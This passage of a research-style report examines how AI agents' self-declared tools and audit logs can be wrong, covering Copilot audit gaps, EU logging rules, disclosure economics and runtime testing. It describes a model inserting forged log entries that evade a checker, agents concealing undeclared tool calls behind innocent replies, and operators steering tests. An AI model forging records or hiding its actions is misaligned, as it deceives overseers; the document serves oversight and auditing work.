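In an earlier test, the program found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs when it used only the exceptions the team had named in advance. Most of these false alarms concerned a run's final tool output, which never appears in the recorded traffic because the harness doesn't send it back to the model. After the team added exceptions for such cases, one false alarm remained. A company that adopts this kind of matching should expect to spend some time working out which mismatches are harmless.

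The team also gave a model the matching rules and asked it to add false entries that the program would miss. The original program checked only whether a matching sentence existed, so it caught all 65 attempts that used new text but missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence. A revised version that let each recorded sentence count only once caught all 50 attempts in a second round.

The source of the second record also matters. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues set up a harness to change failed software tests to passes before the result reached the model or the log. The traffic record then contained the same false passes as the log. The process record included the exit code, a number that a program returns to signal success or failure, and so revealed the false passes in all 11 runs in which a test had failed.

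These were short coding tasks in a sandbox, with at most seven minutes per run, and the team assumed the operator was honest. The team could check that assumption for one set of runs, where the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls were identical to the sandbox's record.

### The Copilot audit gap

Commercial products have also had gaps of this kind. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a company's files and emails to answer employees' questions. According to Microsoft's documentation, one field of Copilot's audit records contains references to all the resources that Copilot accessed for a request.

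In July 2025, Zack Korman, who works for the security training company Pistachio, found that Copilot could summarize a file without the audit log showing that it had accessed the file. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he writes that this happened when he asked Copilot to summarize a file without including a link to it, and that it worked for any file. He had first noticed the problem by chance while testing a product, so he believes that ordinary use had left gaps in many customers' logs.

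Accounts of the gap differ slightly. Korman describes the log as empty, while Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an audit event that lacked the file's name. By the second account, an investigator could have seen when an employee used Copilot, but not which document they read. Korman also notes that, by design, such access appears as a Copilot record and not as ordinary file access by the user. If so, customers had no ordinary access entry to compare with the faulty record.

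The following account of Microsoft's response comes from Korman. The company classified the vulnerability as "important" and told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. It declined to issue a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, because customers would receive the fix automatically. When Korman objected that this was not Microsoft's policy, the company replied that the flaw was not "critical" and so did not qualify for one. On 14 August, it told him that it did not plan to inform customers.

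The fix appears to work. Office 365 for IT Pros tried a similar request afterwards, and the audit record listed the files. But the update cannot add entries that Copilot failed to write earlier, and customers who don't know about the gap have no reason to doubt their older logs. The gap may have existed for a long time. heise's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury, the founder of another company, pointed out the logging errors at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024.

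A second case concerns Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that four kinds of administrative changes left no audit entry, although Microsoft had documented them as logged. Somebody with editing rights could have removed an agent's login requirement, switched off the recording of its conversations, published the new version and extracted its data anonymously, without any of these steps appearing in the log.

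Datadog, which sells log monitoring, found the gap by making each documented change and waiting a day for the log entry. It reported the problem in September 2025. Microsoft rated it "important" too, and in October Datadog confirmed that all four events appeared. By November, two of them were missing again, so a single successful test shows only that logging worked that day. Microsoft worked on another fix, but in March 2026 it told Datadog that its engineers could not reproduce the problem. For a fifth event, Microsoft said that logging was working as intended and changed the documentation instead.

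### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a system must be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and helping the organisations that use it monitor its operation.

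The article specifies log contents only for certain biometric identification systems. Their logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Under Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers must also keep the logs for at least six months in most cases, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control".

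These duties do not apply yet. An amending law postponed the general start date of 2 August 2026, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logging rule now takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI systems in products covered by Annex I. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also lets the Commission limit the requirement for some of these products if product safety law already provides equivalent protection.

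Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on what people use it for. An agent that screens job applicants could fall under Annex III, while the invoice agent probably would not. Even for a high-risk agent, Article 12 does not require an independent record or say who must write the log. An operator could build a system that records events automatically, as the article requires, and still have no evidence that a person approved every payment.

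## Why self-reported disclosures go wrong

The invoice agent's BOM is wrong about its tools, credentials and logs, and the declarer could have made all three errors without lying. A reviewer who wants them corrected needs to know how they arose, because the developer will need help from the finance department if they didn't know the token's scope, or an incentive to be honest if they hid it.

### Four causes

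Sometimes the declarer does not know the relevant facts. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, gives the example of HubSpot Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents from templates. HubSpot cannot foresee every use of these agents, and the business cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. A business that writes an agent BOM must therefore leave some entries about the model blank or repeat what HubSpot says. Friedman and Leiserson expect similar gaps in entries about training data, because many of the largest model companies treat its origin as a trade secret.

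An accurate declaration can also become false within a week. Friedman and Leiserson point out that a system may create an agent for a single task, give it delegated authority, connect it to outside tools and then shut it down. An inventory taken on Monday will not list an agent that exists for ten minutes on Tuesday.

In other cases, the declaration format has no way to record the correct answer. Staufer and colleagues rate autonomy from L1, where the user directs the work, to L5, where the user only observes. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent works in a chat window where its tasks range from answering questions (L1) to acting on websites by itself (L4). If a format has a single entry for autonomy, the declarer has to overstate the agent's autonomy in most conversations or understate it in the riskiest ones. Other entries have no agreed vocabulary. Friedman and Leiserson call the G7's suggested entry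 for "security controls" open-ended, and two companies with the same controls could fill it in quite differently.

Finally, the declarer may gain by leaving something out. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and a browser agent called Comet, publishes the names its programs use to identify themselves to websites, and site owners can use those names to block them. According to Staufer and colleagues, the internet company Cloudflare documented undeclared Perplexity crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) with generic names that evaded such blocks. Perplexity disputed this. If Cloudflare's account is correct, the omission gave Perplexity access to pages whose owners had refused it.

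### The argument that disclosure should become complete

Two economists argued in 1981 that even sellers with something to hide will disclose it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds up to 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have put "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they can conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

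The same reasoning applies to five agents with true risks from 1 (safest) to 5. Each developer knows their own agent's risk and wants a low rating. The reader believes any disclosed risk and assigns each agent whose risk is undisclosed the average risk of all such agents.

| Agents still silent | Rating for silence | Next to disclose | Change in that agent's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.0 | Agent 1 | 3.0 to 1 |
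| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.5 | Agent 2 | 3.5 to 2 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 4.0 | Agent 3 | 4.0 to 3 |
| 4, 5 | 4.5 | Agent 4 | 4.5 to 4 |
| 5 | 5.0 | None | |

Each disclosure makes the remaining group look worse, which gives the next developer a reason to disclose. Economists call this unravelling. At the end, only agent 5 is silent, so the reader knows its risk too.

The result does not depend on the order of disclosure. Suppose a silent group has an average risk of m. A developer whose agent has risk r can get the rating r by disclosing it, so they will stay silent only if m ≤ r. This must hold for every agent in the group. An average can be at or below every number in a group only if all the numbers are equal, so the silent agents must share the same risk. That risk must be 5, because agent 5's developer would gain by joining any silent group with a lower average.

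Grossman found the result fairly obvious for competing sellers and showed that it also holds for a single seller with no rivals. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer's best response is to be extremely sceptical and assume that any data the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

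If the argument held for agents, voluntary declarations would be enough, and regulators would only have to punish lies. It assumes that readers can verify statements, that disclosure is not burdensome, that readers know the declarer has the information, and that readers distrust silence.

### Verification and cost

Grossman limits the argument to claims that a third party can check easily, such as a count of ten oranges. The argument does not cover a promise that the product will "make the buyer happy". Agent declarations contain both kinds of claim. Anyone can compare an open-source tool's description with its code, yet more than a tenth of these descriptions are wrong. Outsiders cannot check the scope of a token in a company's private finance system, and an entry such as "strong safeguards" is too vague for anyone to check.

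*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses statements that a sender can make without effort or penalty and that nobody can verify. The more the sender's and reader's interests differ, the less such a statement can convey, and beyond a certain point it conveys nothing. If nobody could check the five agents, every developer would claim a risk of 1, so a sensible reader would ignore the claims and rate each agent at 3.

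Unverified statements can still be informative when the developer's interests partly coincide with the reader's. The developer of a PDF converter usually wants agents to use it for PDFs, so the claim that it converts them is fairly credible. The developer has no similar reason to mention that it uploads the files to another company. This suggests that a reader should trust an unverified statement about a tool's purpose more than one about its side effects.

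Grossman proposes a guarantee against a failure that anyone can observe when a product's quality is hard to describe or verify. A buyer cannot easily judge how well a manufacturer built a car, but can see when it breaks down. A vendor of invoice agents could similarly promise to cover any payment the agent sends without approval. A vendor with a careless agent would find that promise expensive, so a buyer can infer from an offer of full cover that the agent is probably careful, which the buyer could not infer from a description alone.

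Disclosure may also be burdensome, even though filling in an entry takes only seconds. The developer may have to investigate other companies' components first or reveal a trade secret. Suppose that, because of this burden, a developer discloses only if doing so would lower its agent's risk rating by more than 0.75 points. If only the developers of agents 4 and 5 haven't disclosed, the reader rates both agents at 4.5. Disclosing would lower agent 4's rating by only half a point, so its developer stays silent and the reader cannot tell the two agents apart.

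Disclosing information now can also make it harder to stay silent later. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) cites a model in which a seller withholds good news because buyers would ask for the same information next time, when it might be bad. A developer who publishes safety results for one version of an agent faces this problem with the next version.

### Whether the declarer knows

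Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, considered the case where investors are unsure whether a company's manager has any news. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and appear to have no news.

A larger version of the earlier example shows where unravelling stops. There are now ten agents, two at each level of risk. In each pair, one developer has tested their agent and knows its risk. The other has not and cannot prove it. The five developers who don't know have nothing to disclose, and their agents have an average risk of 3. If the informed developers of agents with risks of 4 and 5 also stay silent, the average for the seven silent agents is:

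(5 × 3 + 4 + 5) ÷ 7 ≈ 3.4

The reader rates every silent developer's agent at 3.4, the average risk among those agents. An informed developer whose agent has a risk of 3 will disclose it, since 3 is better than 3.4, but the informed developers at 4 and 5 are better off silent. The reader has calculated the average correctly but cannot tell the two developers who are hiding something from the five who don't know their agents' risk. An untested agent with a true risk of 1 therefore also gets a rating of 3.4.

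Agent declarations fit this model well, because a reader who sees "credential_scope: unknown" can reasonably believe that the developer never checked. Some developers may prefer not to check. Jin and colleagues cite work by Matthews and Postlewaite, also from 1985, in which sellers avoid collecting data on quality so that nobody can later demand it. Friedman and Leiserson would make ignorance a weaker excuse by requiring producers to know what is in their products and to answer customers' questions about it, even if they don't publish an inventory.

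Milgrom also requires that the reader can detect any withholding. A reader can see that a field is blank but not that a tool is missing from a list, so even a very sceptical reader gives the invoice agent's developer no reason to add the third tool. A reader who suspected every list of omitting a payment tool would penalise developers whose lists are complete but who cannot prove it.

### An experiment on silence

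Jin and colleagues tested the remaining premise, that readers distrust silence, in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. They recruited 324 people, mostly undergraduates, for 45 rounds of a game in pairs. In each round, a computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and showed it to the sender. The sender could report the number or skip the report, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number in steps of a half. If the number was b and the guess was a, the payoffs were:

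receiver: 110 − 20 × |b − a|^1.4

sender: 110 − 20 × |5 − a|^1.4

The receiver earned more for guessing accurately, and the sender earned more when the receiver guessed higher, whatever the number was. High numbers were therefore good news for the sender, unlike on the risk scale above. All participants knew the rules, so receivers could be sure that a sender who reported nothing had chosen to withhold a number. In theory, senders should report every number from 2 up, and receivers should guess 1 when they see no report.

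| Number drawn | Share of senders who reported it | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | Any share |
| 2 | 44.5% | 100% |
| 3 | Over 80% | 100% |
| 4 or 5 | Over 90% | 100% |

Senders with high numbers behaved much as the theory predicts, but most senders with a 2 didn't report it, and they benefited from hiding it. In sessions without feedback, receivers guessed about 2.2 or 2.3 on average when a sender reported nothing, while the reporting rates imply that the hidden numbers averaged only about 1.7. Receivers did guess below 3, the average of all the numbers, but not low enough to make hiding a 2 unprofitable.

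After the 45 rounds, the team asked participants what they thought others had done. Senders' beliefs about receivers' guesses were accurate on average. Receivers knew that hardly anyone reported a 1, but they underestimated how many senders reported a 2 or a 3. They therefore thought a hidden number was more likely to be a 2 or a 3 than it was. In sessions where people switched roles, many who hid bad numbers shrewdly as senders were still too trusting as receivers.

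Feedback made the main difference. When participants learned the true number after every round, their average guess after a sender stayed silent fell to 1.9, and behaviour eventually matched the prediction. Without feedback, it never did, even after the team showed participants how often senders had reported each number. In the journal version, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) still conclude that many receivers are not sceptical enough without repeated feedback.

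Jin and colleagues warn that the effect may differ in size in real markets. A professional security reviewer may well be more suspicious than a student, but reviewers rarely get the kind of feedback that worked in the laboratory. If they approve an agent with a blank entry for credentials, they will probably learn what access it has only if something goes wrong. Their task is also harder than the receivers' was, because a real declarer may not know the answer or may lie.

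### Privacy labels, software inventories and model cards

Other self-reported disclosure schemes have been running for longer, but studies of them do not give a single error rate because some measure false statements and others measure missing ones.

Apple and Google require developers to declare which data their apps collect. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,759 iPhone apps and their network traffic. About a fifth had labels stating that they collected no data. Of these, about 80% contained code from a tracking company, and roughly two-thirds contacted a known tracking domain when first opened. Apple exempts some data collection from its labels, so some of these labels may have been accurate, but the traffic is much stronger evidence of a false label than the presence of tracking code.

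Mozilla's *See No Evil* (2023) compared the labels of 40 popular Google Play apps with the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies for nearly 80%. Google objected that a privacy policy may cover all of a company's products, while a label describes one app. The objection has some force, because a discrepancy between two statements by the same company does not show which one is wrong, or whether they describe the same thing.

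Some errors in software inventories are unintentional. In *On the Correctness of Metadata-based SBOM Generation*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2024) ran four popular inventory programs on 7,876 open-source projects. The programs produced inconsistent lists for the same projects, and all four left out components. Automatically generating an agent BOM removes one temptation to hide things, but a company may still unknowingly publish an incomplete list.

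The best evidence on model documentation concerns sections left blank. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Model cards are descriptions that developers publish alongside their models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently. They were least likely to complete the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation, where bad news would be most likely to appear. Those sections also take more work, so developers may have left them blank to save effort as well as to conceal problems.

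### What agent developers disclose

The latest AI Agent Index covers 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Staufer and colleagues chose agents that could act with little supervision, that the public could use without programming, and that had many users or an important developer. Seven authors used public sources to fill in 45 entries for each agent, and at least one other annotator reviewed every entry. Developers had four weeks to correct the results. Only 23% replied, and four made substantive comments.

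The Index separates "None", a confirmed absence, from "None found", which means that the team found no public information. Of the 1,350 entries, 227 were "None found". They were concentrated in the eight entries per agent on safety:

| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety entries without public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
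| Business workflow agents | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| All | 30 | 135 of 240 (56%) |

By comparison, only 8% of the other entries had no information that the team could find. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with public information for all eight safety entries, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information for one. Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents. Nine agents had published scores for capabilities such as coding or using a computer. Four had a safety document about the agent itself rather than the underlying model, although the number given in one of the paper's case studies is two.

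Four agents that run by themselves had no documented way for users to stop them. For 21 agents, the team found no statement about whether the agent tells people by default that they are dealing with an AI.

These figures measure non-disclosure. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, so the Index does not show whether the filled entries are true or whether an agent with blank entries is unsafe. A developer may have run tests and kept the results private, shared them only with customers, or never run any. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* goes further than this evidence when it describes developers as "withholding evidence" of their safety practices, because a developer that ran no tests has no results to withhold. A duty to publish test results would also have little effect on such a developer.

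The Index includes statements that a reader could not verify. HubSpot reports that a security firm, PacketLabs, tested Breeze for weaknesses, but HubSpot has not published the method or results. The statement may well be true, but a buyer cannot tell whether the testers tried to make an agent misuse its tools. Perplexity's list of crawlers is the closest thing in the Index to a false declaration, and the evidence for that came from Cloudflare's observations of web traffic, not Perplexity's documents.

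The results fit poorly with the prediction that developers will disclose everything. Developers with good safety results would publish them if they expected buyers to assume the worst about missing ones. Perhaps few developers have good results, or publishing them is too burdensome, or buyers don't penalise silence. The Index cannot show which explanation is right, but the experiment makes the last one plausible.

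An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), found the same imbalance, with ample information about what agents can do and little about safety. Staufer and colleagues changed the selection rules and the entries for the later edition, so comparing the two sets of figures does not show whether disclosure has improved. Both editions rely on public documents, which may understate the information business customers receive under contract. The later edition covered only documents in English and Mandarin.

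As an outside source, the Index makes developers' omissions easier to see because it covers the same 45 questions for every agent. A reader may not notice that a product page never mentions outside testing, but the Index shows "None found" beside that question. This comes closer to meeting Milgrom's condition that readers can detect withholding, though only for the questions on the list.

### Is an imperfect declaration better than none?

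Friedman and Leiserson expect the largest model companies to leave out the origin of their training data, but they would keep the entry anyway and have the absence recorded as a "known unknown". A widely used format that asks for the information could gradually change what customers expect, especially if large buyers insist on it. Early work on software inventories followed a similar plan, which its supporters summed up as "crawl, then walk, then run". Writing about AgentRiskBOM, Dutta and Moharir similarly note that a written claim gives reviewers something concrete to validate.

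Staufer and colleagues are more worried that disclosures will reassure buyers without good reason. A buyer may read a detailed report about a model and conclude that the agent built on it is safe, although the agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and rules. They also see a weak form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish general principles but only some of the evidence needed to judge the risk. Developers cite a safety framework for half of the agents in the Index but publish no internal safety results for five-sixths of them.

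Friedman and Leiserson warn that companies may have too little reason to collect the data if requirements are vague and companies merely attest that they meet them. Unclear standards could also lead companies to spend money on information that does little to reduce risk.

The harm from a false declaration depends largely on what the reader would have done without it. With no BOM for the invoice agent, a cautious company would probably have examined the agent by hand. The false BOM let the agent skip human review, so the company was worse off than with no BOM at all. But if a reviewer had tested the entry "payment drafts only" by trying to send a small payment with the token in a test account, the false entry would have led them to the problem within minutes.

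The case for imperfect declarations is strong when someone will test the entries and weak when a program accepts them as given. Testing the listed entries would still not reveal the payment tool, which is unlisted. If nobody will test an entry, an honest "unknown" is more useful than a confident guess, as long as the program does not count it as zero.

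## Testing and observing the running agent

Observing the invoice agent while it runs may reveal the payment tool that its BOM leaves out. A tester can send the agent requests and watch what it does, or an inventory program can build the BOM from the tools and components it detects the agent using. Neither method needs the source code that description-code comparisons depend on, and both can catch errors caused by one customer's settings. However, they only cover what the agent does while it is being tested or monitored.

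### How AgentTrust works

AgentTrust is an open-source program from the software company Red Hat that tests whether an agent keeps to the abilities on its agent card. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026), an August post by Yamin Cohen, explains it with a weather agent whose card lists one ability, looking up current weather conditions for cities. From the card, AgentTrust generates three kinds of request:

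- In-scope requests match the declared ability, such as a question about the weather in Paris.
- Out-of-scope requests have nothing to do with it, such as scheduling a meeting, and the agent should refuse them.
- Near-miss requests are on a related topic but fall outside the ability. One asks how much snow Boston got last winter, which is a historical total and not a current condition.

AgentTrust sends each request as an ordinary user message. A language model scores the reply from 0 to 1, using a different rubric for each kind of request. If the tester has access to the agent's internals, AgentTrust also checks the trace, a record of the tool calls the agent made during the exchange. It gets the trace from MLflow, a program for monitoring AI software.

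The tools that the agent calls for in-scope requests form a baseline. The judge compares each tool with the card, and AgentTrust treats a tool that fits none of the declared abilities as undeclared. This step requires judgment because an A2A card lists abilities, not tools. For example, a weather agent might use a mapping service to find the coordinates of Paris, and a judge could reasonably accept or reject that tool.

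The trace can lower the judge's score but not raise it. In the examples below, the judge's scores and the calendar tool are invented:

| Request | Reply | Tool calls in the trace | Judge's score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather in Paris | Current conditions | Weather tool | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Weather in Tokyo | General remarks on the climate | None | 0.6 | 0 |
| Hiking trails near Denver | Trails, with the weather | Weather tool | 0.4 | 0.2 |
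| Schedule a meeting | Polite refusal | Undeclared calendar tool | 1.0 | 0, for this request and for the whole agent |

The Tokyo reply scores zero because the agent answered from what its model had learned in training, although it had looked up live data for other in-scope requests. For the Denver request, the agent used a declared tool on a task it should have refused, so AgentTrust halves the score. A single call to an undeclared tool reduces the agent's entire trust score to zero, because Red Hat considers every other score unreliable after that. One mistake by the judge about a mapping service could therefore cause an honest agent to fail. AgentTrust ignores tool calls that return an error, since these reflect the reliability of the service behind the tool.

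### When the reply looks fine

Anyone who read only the reply would judge the refusal in the last row to be correct. But a model writes its reply after calling its tools, and the reply may not mention those calls. The agent could read the appointments in the user's calendar and then say that it can only help with the weather.

An outside tester can often see only an agent's reply, because A2A agents do not have to show each other how they work. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, calls this principle "opaque execution". A company that delegates work to another company's agent can use AgentTrust's text scoring, but that scoring would miss the calendar tool. The agent's operator can normally see the traces, but is often also the party that made the declaration.

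An outside tester can still check the quality of an agent's work. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, gives the example of an agent that advertises summaries of legal clauses but runs on a cheap model that confuses which party must compensate the other. Its summary reads well and no error message appears. Mittal proposes that the customer first send the agent a contract for which the customer already knows the right answer. This can expose a false claim of competence, but a correct summary does not show which tools the agent used or where it sent the contract.

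Test results can also go out of date because, as Mittal points out, a provider can replace the model behind an advertisement without changing the advertisement. The paper, which is conceptual, proposes giving test results an expiry date and requiring new tests whenever the provider changes versions. If the provider doesn't announce the change, the customer can detect it only by repeating the tests. Donheiser (2026), in *Behavioral testing for AI agents*, begins with a similar problem, in which an update passes all its tests but the agent then uses its search tool differently in production. Agents can respond differently to the same request, so one successful run is weak evidence even about the current version.

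*We Have All the Cards* (2026) presents a program that checks only the agent card, looking for deceptive content before another agent relies on it. The paper acknowledges that a provider could publish a harmless card and run a malicious agent, and it recommends monitoring the agent's behaviour after the first call.

### The limits of AgentTrust

Red Hat describes a method but does not report what share of violations AgentTrust misses or what share of honest agents it wrongly penalises. Red Hat also states that violations cluster around near-miss requests, which is plausible, but gives no counts.

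The developers acknowledge that because the judge is a language model, it may make the same mistakes as the agent it is judging, and that a hostile agent could word its replies to exploit the judge's known biases. They also note that the baseline works best for agents with few tools. If an agent has dozens and uses some rarely, in-scope requests may not trigger every legitimate tool.

AgentTrust also tests only single exchanges. Suppose the invoice agent's payment tool requires the number of an existing draft. A user would ask for a draft in one message and tell the agent to send it in the next, so a test that ends after the first reply would never reach the payment tool.

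A vague card can also make scoring inconsistent. The weather agent's card describes its ability as looking up current conditions, but its tags include "forecast". One tester could treat a question about tomorrow's weather as in scope and another could treat it as a near miss, so they would score the same behaviour differently. As with skill descriptions, a developer who wants the agent to pass has a reason to write a broad card.

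### Inventories built at runtime

A company can have software observe the agent and write a declaration, instead of testing an existing one. OWASP's AgBOM, an inventory of an agent's components, should update whenever those components change. The invoice agent's inventory would therefore list the payment tool once the developer connects it, even if the agent never uses it. However, permission changes are not among the listed triggers for an update, so giving the agent access to payroll would leave the inventory unchanged. OWASP's specification includes no evaluation of how complete these inventories are.

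An inventory of parts also doesn't explain why an agent used one of them. In *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a graph called Agent-BOM that links an agent's tools, prompts and memory to its goals, reasoning and actions during a run. If the agent deletes a file, an investigator can trace the links back to see whether a user requested the deletion or hidden instructions in a document caused it, and forward to see what else was affected. The team wrote a plug-in that builds the graph from live runs of OpenClaw, an agent program, and used it to reconstruct attacks in four scenarios. In one, false information that entered the agent's memory in one session led it to misuse a tool later. The four scenarios show that the graph can represent such attacks, but not how often it would miss one.

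Researchers have more precise measures for software packages. Radanliev, Maple and colleagues (2026), in *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs*, take snapshots of a program's environment at the start, midway through the run and just before it writes its output. They merge the three, so the inventory includes packages that the program downloads as it runs. They then compare the inventory I with R, the set of components that the program loaded:

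capture rate = |I ∩ R| ÷ |R|

missed share = |R − I| ÷ |R|

The same formulas apply to the invoice agent, whose BOM lists two of its three tools. If the agent uses all three during a run, the BOM captures two-thirds of them and misses one-third. If it never uses the unlisted payment tool, R contains only the two listed tools and the capture rate is 100%. The formulas count only tools used during the run, so an unused tool cannot count as missing. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026) makes a similar comparison for software written by AI agents. It traces each program's requests to the operating system to find which declared packages the program loads, so it also can't account for packages that the program would load only in other runs.

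Radanliev, Maple and colleagues' main result is a reproducibility score of 98.6%, compared with 87.4% for ReproZip, the best of three older programs. The score measures how closely a repeated run matches the original in its output, environment and security findings. ReproZip was not designed to produce security findings, and the gap was smaller for the environment alone, at 100% to 94.7%. A repeatable run can still have an incomplete inventory. The test jobs were data analyses in R and Python, and the paper's "agents" are rule-based modules that collect the inventory. The results are therefore weak evidence about language-model agents, which choose their own tools.

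*Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method that uses runtime evidence to decide which known security flaws matter. A helper program runs beside the AI system and records its system calls, privileges, loaded libraries, network connections and tool calls. The method counts a flaw as a threat only if the faulty component is present, the system uses it and the environment would allow an attack. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.93, compared with 0.78 for matching an inventory of the system's components against databases of known flaws. Runtime evidence and a more detailed inventory changed the verdict in 31% of cases involving AI-specific components.

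These figures are less impressive than they look, because the team had no outside source of correct answers. It derived the answers by applying its own rules to the same telemetry (the data that the helper program records), so the score of 0.93 mostly measures consistency with those rules. When the team deleted 10% to 30% of the telemetry, the rules tended to classify flaws as "Not Affected". Radanliev and colleagues call this conservative, but for a security reviewer it is the opposite, because it resembles counting a blank field as zero risk. A reviewer can reasonably dismiss a flaw that requires an outbound connection if a network rule blocks all such connections. Seeing no connection in one run is a much weaker reason to dismiss it, because, as the team acknowledges, a run may not trigger every path an attacker could use.

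### How many requests are enough

Suppose a share q of test requests would trigger an undeclared tool, and the requests are independent of each other. Each request misses the tool with probability 1 − q, so the probability that n requests all miss it is:

(1 − q)ⁿ

| Share of requests that trigger the tool | Chance that 100 requests all miss it | Chance that 300 all miss it | Requests needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
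|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 2,995 |

A tester who suspects that the invoice agent can send payments can make a test more likely to reveal this by asking the agent to pay a bill today. If one in ten such requests triggers the payment tool, about 30 requests will very likely reveal it. Near-miss requests also improve the odds, but someone has to think of the right ones.

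By the same calculation, a tester who sees no undeclared call in 300 requests can be 95% confident that q is below about 1%. If the company sends the agent 10,000 similar requests a month, the agent could still make almost 100 undeclared payments in that time.

Real tests often reveal less than the formula suggests. If 300 requests are rewordings of the same ten, they may reveal little more than ten would, and ten requests would miss a tool with a q of 1% about 90% of the time. The tests may also differ from everyday requests. If the agent sends payments only at the end of the quarter and all the tests run mid-quarter, q is zero during testing and no number of tests will reveal the payment tool.

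Observation can therefore show that a list is incomplete, but not that it is complete. A single payment shows that the BOM's list of two tools is wrong. But however many tests run without a payment, the agent could still have a third tool that they did not trigger.

### Where the sensor sits

The calculation above assumes that the tester notices every call to the undeclared tool. If the sensor records only a share d of these calls, the probability of missing the tool is (1 − qd)ⁿ. With a q of 1% and a sensor that records half the calls, the chance of missing the tool after 300 requests is 22% instead of 5%. If the calls bypass the sensor entirely, d is zero and sending more requests will not reveal the tool.

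What a sensor can record depends on where it sits. For the invoice agent, a company could choose among these:

| Where the tester looks | What it shows | What it can miss | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's replies | What the agent tells the user | Any tool call | Anyone who can use the agent |
| Tracing code in the agent's software | Tool calls and their inputs | Calls that bypass the tracing code | The agent's operator |
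| A monitor on the agent's computer | Programs, files and connections | What a remote server does with a request | Whoever runs the computer |
| The finance system | Requests that reach it | Actions in other systems | The finance department |

A company can combine several methods of observation. A monitor on the agent's computer might show that the agent connected to the finance system, but not the contents of an encrypted request. The finance system would show that the request was a payment. A remote tool is harder to observe because its server can send a copy of an invoice to another company without leaving any sign on the agent's computer.

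Test results also depend on who runs the tests. An operator testing its own agent can choose easy requests or leave out bad results. If an outsider runs the tests, an operator that recognises the requests could direct them to a better-behaved version of the agent. Customers can make this harder by testing from ordinary accounts at unannounced times and continuing to check the agent's behaviour in daily use.

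## Safe defaults and enforced limits

Tests cannot rule out undeclared tools, so a company can set up its systems to block any such tool or require a person's approval to use it. An omission from the BOM would then show up as a feature that fails.

### Fail-safe defaults

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The system refuses access by default, and its designers specify when it grants access. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the principle to a suggestion E. Glaser made in 1965.

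They argue that designers of a large system will give some objects too little thought. Suppose an administrator lists the operations that the invoice agent may perform and forgets to include drafting. The agent fails the first time it tries to draft, somebody complains, and the administrator corrects the list. If the administrator instead lists forbidden operations and forgets to include payments, the agent works normally and nobody notices the gap until a payment goes wrong.

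Two other principles also apply to agents. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder are wary of designs that save time by remembering an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. Psychological acceptability means that protection must be easy enough for people to use correctly as a matter of routine, and a default that constantly interrupts them makes that difficult.

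As a safe default, a system can ask a person about anything undeclared or block it. Unlike worst-case scoring of blank fields, both defaults can also catch silent omissions. A program that handles the invoice agent's calls can check each one against the BOM and find that the payment tool is not listed, which a reader could not tell from the BOM alone. Neither default helps if the declaration lists a dangerous tool as safe.

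### How often annotations are missing

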